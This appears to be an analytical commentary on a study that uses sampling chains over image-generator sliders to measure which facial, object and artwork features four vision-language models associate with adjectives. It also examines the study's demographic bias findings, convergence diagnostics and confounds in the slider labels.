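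Changing one slider at a time can still trap a chain, as changing one word at a time did with BERT. If a judge tends to choose serious faces with glasses and smiling faces without them, but to reject the other two combinations, a chain could stay with one kind of face for a long time.

### What the choices have to satisfy

The sampler assumes that the probability of choosing settings z′ over z is

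1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Cherep and colleagues need it to hold only for pairs that differ on one slider, a weaker requirement than holding for every pair. They expect it to hold approximately because each slider moves the picture along one CLIP direction and has a similar effect whatever the starting picture.

However, the single-slider choices must still be consistent with one score for each face. Suppose a judge prefers a smile by 3 to 1 among faces without glasses, and prefers glasses by 2 to 1 among smiling faces. A smiling face with glasses is then six times as probable as a face with neither. If the judge also prefers glasses by 4 to 1 among unsmiling faces, it must prefer a smile by 1.5 to 1 among faces with glasses. If it instead prefers a smile by 3 to 1 among those faces, these last two preferences make a smiling face with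 glasses 12 times as probable as a face with neither, and no set of scores fits all four preferences. The chain would then settle on a compromise that depends on the order of the sliders, as with BERT's conflicting predictions.

Right angles between CLIP directions don't rule this out, because they are a property of the pictures, not of the judge's preferences. A researcher could test the assumption directly by drawing the four faces and repeating each comparison many times.

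### The main associations

Cherep and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL 235B on 23 targets. Eight are adjectives for faces, eight are properties of objects such as "throwable", five are descriptions of artworks, and two are "authentic" and "manipulated", applied to photographs of city scenes. Each model ran ten chains of 2,000 trials per target, or 1.84 million trials across all models. Each slider had 200 chances to change in each chain.

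They summarise each slider by its median setting after burn-in. A judge with no preference would give a median of 0.5. These are some of the medians for faces:

| Target | Slider | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | Eyeglasses | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Hardworking | Eyeglasses | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Fun | Smiling | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
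| Trustworthy | Smiling | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Trustworthy | Feminine | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Trustworthy | Eyeglasses | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Attractive | East Asian | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Youthful | East Asian | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Criminal | Masculine/Receding Hairline | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Criminal | Feminine | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

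Suppose the log of the density changes at a constant rate along a slider. If the median is 0.85, the top of the slider is about 95 times as probable as the bottom, and the judge would choose the top over the bottom 99% of the time. If the median is 0.54, the top is only 1.4 times as probable, and the judge would choose it 58% of the time.

On that scale, the link between eyeglasses and intelligence is strong in all four models, but the link between smiling and trustworthiness varies much more across them. Averaged over the four models, Smiling is the top slider for "trustworthy" at 0.645, with Feminine close behind at 0.633. Claude and GPT-5.4 both have higher medians for Feminine than for Smiling. Without Gemini, Feminine would narrowly come first.

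Averages also hide similar differences between the models for "manipulated". Cherep and colleagues report that the models converge on signs of editing, and that black and white is among the strongest. The median for the black-and-white slider is 0.87 for Claude and 0.72 for Gemini, but only 0.51 for GPT-5.4 and 0.48 for Qwen.

A median near 0.5 doesn't always mean indifference. For "youthful", Gemini's median on the Feminine slider is 0.49, but the middle half of its settings runs from 0.43 to 0.61. For an indifferent judge it would run from 0.25 to 0.75, so Gemini's chains concentrated on intermediate settings.

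For objects, many medians are close to 0.5 because the sliders mostly changed the object's material and finish, such as how metallic or translucent it looked. GPT-5.4's ten medians for "sittable", for example, all lie between 0.45 and 0.54. The generator always drew "a single decorative colored object", and no slider was labeled for size or for a flat, raised surface, so this experiment could hardly reveal what a model expects something sittable to look like.

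### Demographic associations

For "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking", all four models have medians below 0.5 on both the East Asian slider and the Masculine/Receding Hairline slider. The Feminine slider is below 0.5 in all four models for "criminal" and, by a smaller margin, for "intelligent". It is above 0.5 for "attractive" and "trustworthy" in three.

Cherep and colleagues argue that these preferences depend on the target and aren't simply a bias against one end of a slider. They point to the East Asian slider, which is well above 0.5 for "youthful" in three models, and the masculine slider, which is above 0.5 for "criminal" in three.

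They call the results candidate biases that need further scrutiny, and say that the chains establish only the direction of a preference. The preference could come from pretraining, post-training or an interaction with the generator. They stress that the results describe the generator, sliders and judge together, and that the agreement they report between models is only about direction.

Agreement between the models on direction is weak evidence when the medians are close to 0.5. If every preference were random, all four models would still fall on the same side of 0.5 in one in eight of the 80 combinations of face targets and sliders, or about ten. The medians for Feminine and "intelligent" are 0.42, 0.46, 0.34 and 0.49, so their agreement could easily be chance. The East Asian result is much harder to attribute to chance, because it recurs in all four models for four related targets, often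 by a wide margin.

### How far the models agree

Cherep and colleagues also ranked the sliders for each target and compared the rankings between every pair of models. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Across the six pairs of models, typical correlations were 0.42 to 0.69 for authenticity, 0.30 to 0.56 for faces and objects, and 0.07 to 0.30 for artworks. The researchers suggest that models agree when a concept has a clear visual signature, as an edited photograph does, and use different cues when the concept is diffuse, like "cheap" art.

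Noise may also contribute to the low agreement about art. Claude's 50 medians for artworks all lie between 0.35 and 0.61, and when ten medians are so close together, small random errors can reorder them completely. Gemini's medians for art vary more, but its art chains were the least settled in the study. The correlation of 0.07 between these two models could therefore reflect noise as much as real differences between them.

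### Ratings and paired comparisons

Cherep and colleagues compared their results with two simpler baselines that use a fixed set of images, since there would be little reason to run a chain if simpler questions gave the same answers. For each set, they chose starting settings and varied one slider while holding the other nine fixed. In the rating baseline, the judge scored each image from 1 to 10 for how well it matched the target, and the researchers weighted the slider settings by these scores. In the paired baseline, the judge chose between two images that differed only in that slider's setting, and the researchers fitted a score that changes linearly with the setting.

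Both baselines gave distributions closer to uniform than the chains did. Cherep and colleagues treat distance from uniform as a measure of how informative a result is, but note that a concentrated distribution can still be wrong. Some of the difference comes from how the baselines are calculated. With ratings from 1 to 10 as weights, the best image can count at most ten times as much as the worst, while a median of 0.85 corresponds to a ratio of about 95. A straight-line score also can't represent a preference for intermediate settings, such as Gemini's on the Feminine slider.

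The baselines ignore dependence between sliders, so their results should differ most from the chains' results when sliders interact. Cherep and colleagues measured interaction as the average strength of the correlations between sliders in the chain's samples. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.63 (p = 0.02) with the disagreement between methods. By the usual formula, these values imply only 13 or 14 data points.

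That result fits the idea that the chains find combinations of features that single sliders miss, but chains that haven't settled could also produce it. If each of ten chains gets stuck at a different random face, the pooled samples amount to only ten points, and the correlation between two unrelated sliders will average about 0.27 in absolute value. The medians will also be noisy, which increases the disagreement with the baselines. Repeating the calculation with only the well-settled chains would help separate the two explanations.

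The two baselines show that ratings and simple comparisons give weaker results than the chains. Neither asks a model to describe its associations in words, so they don't test whether a model would deny linking trustworthiness with ethnicity.

### A check with colours

To test the sampler without an image generator, Cherep and colleagues ran it on plain colour tiles with sliders for hue, saturation and lightness. They used the eight words from the earlier human experiment, including "lemon" and "lavender". For every word, the samples centred on the expected colour.

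This check shows that the procedure can find the right region from choices alone. But it used only Qwen, so it doesn't show that the other three judges' choices suit the sampler. It also used three sliders instead of ten, so each slider had about 667 chances to change per chain, compared with 200 in the main experiment. Finally, the check looked at where the colours were centred, so it wouldn't detect a judge that always picked the better match. Such a judge would also end up at yellow for "lemon", but its samples would be far too concentrated.

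### Chains that had not settled

Gemini has the most extreme medians in both directions, but many of its chains disagree with one another. The table shows the share of slider measurements with a high R-hat and the median rate at which the judge accepted a proposed image.

| Images | Model | R-hat above 1.1 | R-hat above 1.5 | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | 1% | 20% |
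| Faces | GPT-5.4 | 49% | 0% | 23% |
| Faces | Qwen3-VL 235B | 81% | 22% | 14% |
| Faces | Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 32% | 15% |
| Artworks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 0% | 36% |
| Artworks | GPT-5.4 | 14% | 0% | 28% |
| Artworks | Qwen3-VL 235B | 94% | 50% | 8% |
| Artworks | Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 58% | 7% |

An R-hat of 1.5 means that the variance between the chains' averages is 1.25 times the variance within a chain, so more than half of the total variation depends on which chain a sample came from.

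Statisticians now recommend much stricter limits than either column uses. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) advise using samples only if R-hat is below 1.01, because it can fall below 1.1 well before a chain has converged. They also recommend having the equivalent of at least 400 independent samples. For faces, the correlation between successive settings of a slider averaged 0.77 for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 0.85 for Gemini. If that correlation shrinks by a constant factor with each step, the 2,000 settings from ten chains are equivalent to about 260 independent ones for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 160 for Gemini, before discarding burn-in.

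R-hat also measures convergence for only one slider at a time. As *On the use of a local R-hat to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (2022) explains, this doesn't guarantee that the joint distribution has converged. For example, smiles and glasses might always appear together in one chain and never in another. If each feature is equally common in both chains, R-hat will still be close to 1 for both sliders. This matters here because the main advantage claimed for the chains is that they recover combinations of features.

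Unsettled chains still contain some information. In the worst case, each chain contributes only one independent setting, and the median of ten random settings has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Gemini's 0.87 for masculine features and "criminal" would still be distinguishable from 0.5, but its 0.65 for eyeglasses and "trustworthy" would not. The strong results for Claude and GPT-5.4 are more reliable because almost none of their measurements exceed 1.5.

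### Strong associations or decisive choices

Cherep and colleagues suggest that Gemini and Qwen may have more decisive priors, so a random proposal is less likely to win. That would explain both the low acceptance rates and the slow chains. But sharper choices exaggerate whatever preferences a judge has, so a more decisive judge doesn't necessarily have stronger associations. GPT-5.4's median for smiling and "trustworthy" is 0.59 and Gemini's is 0.81. Under the earlier assumption of a constant rate of change, making GPT-5.4's choices about five times as decisive would raise its median to Gemini's.

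Sharpening never reverses a preference, so it can't explain differences like the one for "serious", where the Masculine/Receding Hairline slider has a median of 0.69 for GPT-5.4 and 0.25 for Gemini.

Results from a second version of the sampler hint at how decisive the judges are. This version proposed small changes instead of completely random settings, and adjusted the size of the changes to aim for an acceptance rate of 27%. Under the Barker rule, a judge should accept almost half of very small changes, because the two images are nearly equally good. Yet the changes often shrank to a tenth of the slider or less while acceptance stayed between 5% and 15%. Cherep and colleagues attribute this to steep local changes in the judge's preference. A judge that nearly always picks the better of two similar images would behave this way once the chain reached a peak, and its samples would show little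 of the variety it tolerates. Another possible explanation is that small changes to a slider sometimes altered the image a great deal.

Models often favour one option even when they have no reason to. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models to choose at random between equivalent options, 50 times per question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.068 on the English image tasks, on an index where 0 means the same choice every time and 1 means perfectly even choices. Such a model might consistently prefer one of two faces because of a trivial visual difference.

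Position is another source of arbitrary choices. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model selecting from small pools of images picked the first one 44.8% of the time, compared with the 27.8% expected if its choices were spread evenly across positions. Reordering the images changed its choice for 54% of the prompts. This persisted when the images were labelled with two-character codes instead of letters.

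Cherep and colleagues randomise the order of every pair, so position doesn't favour any kind of face. But position bias still makes preferences look weaker, as it does in GPT-4's colour chains, so a model with more of this bias could appear to have milder associations than another. Showing every pair in both orders would measure the effect.

### What the labels and the generator leave out

The slider names come from an automatic procedure. For faces, Claude 5 Fable produced 261 candidate labels, and an embedding model measured how much better each label fitted the images at the top of a slider than those at the bottom. Cherep and colleagues then assigned a different label to each slider, and another language model refined the names. The leading candidates show how mixed some sliders are:

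| Final label | Other leading candidates |
|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Full beard, long beard, trimmed beard, stubble |
| Smiling | East Asian ethnicity, Southeast Asian ethnicity, grinning, smirking |
| East Asian | Bloodshot eyes, freckled skin, monolid eyes, Southeast Asian ethnicity |
| Earrings | Female presenting, feminine, Southeast Asian ethnicity, Pacific Islander ethnicity |

The Eyeglasses slider may therefore add beards as well as glasses. Beards probably don't explain that slider's link with intelligence, though, because the Beard/Facial Hair slider has medians of only 0.50 to 0.59 for that target. The East Asian slider is more worrying because, if it also makes eyes bloodshot, it could lower a face's attractiveness for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. Attributing that result to ethnicity alone would require an experiment that changed only one trait at a time.

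Some medians also make little sense if the labels are accurate. The slider labelled Child has a median below 0.5 for "youthful" in three of the four models. The Textured/Dusty slider has a median below 0.5 for "rough", also in three models, and its strongest candidate label was "gray". The judges may have strange expectations, but more plausibly the labels describe the sliders poorly.

The generator also limits the estimates. The chains estimate p(x|c) rather than p(x), only over the images that FLUX and ten sliders can produce, and on the sliders' own scales.

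Cherep and colleagues tested which faces the sliders could reach by running Qwen chains for ten demographic descriptions and having Gemini check whether the resulting faces matched. The faces matched eight of the descriptions every time, but they matched "hispanic person" only 20% of the time and "elderly person" never. As they acknowledge, a group's absence from the samples is uninformative if the sliders can't produce faces from that group. For example, this experiment would not detect a model's strong association between trustworthiness and elderly faces.

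Harrison and colleagues had a similar problem with StyleGAN. They advise treating such results as exploratory and, ideally, confirming them in controlled experiments that don't use the generator. Six of the eight face adjectives come from their study, but their sliders were different, so we can't use the two sets of results to tell whether the models' associations are stronger than people's. Testing people and models with the same sliders would allow that comparison.

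### Knowing a stereotype and relying on it

A model might choose the face with glasses because it has learned that people consider glasses a sign of intelligence. The model has to choose the face that "better matches" an adjective, but the question doesn't specify whose opinion counts. A model that reports common stereotypes and a model that uses them in its own judgments could therefore produce identical chains.

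*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) explicitly requests the first kind of answer. Its prompt tells the model to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if those judgments reflect stereotypes. Running the same chains once with that instruction and once with an instruction to judge only from relevant evidence would show how much the result depends on the role a model takes. If the preference for glasses disappeared under the second instruction, an auditor would have less reason to worry about it.

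The target word might also matter less than it seems. *VisionQ* (2026) trained a model to compare the outputs of computer-vision methods on a named criterion. Changing the criterion altered only 16 to 21% of its answers, about twice as many as rewording the question did. The four models tested with sliders clearly responded to the target in some cases. For example, Gemini's median for the East Asian slider was 0.16 for "attractive" and 0.79 for "youthful". But where several related adjectives give similar results, the results may reflect the judge's general preference for certain faces.

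Cherep and colleagues say their experiments can't establish whether any of these preferences affect later decisions. A hiring model that also reads a CV might give the photograph almost no weight, or might rely on it when two candidates are otherwise equal. Testing this means changing a photograph within a realistic task and measuring whether the decision changes. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, using choices between systematically edited images to infer what influences a model's decisions. The associations from the sampling chains could suggest which edits to test, starting with those strong in Claude and GPT-5.4, whose chains came closest to settling.
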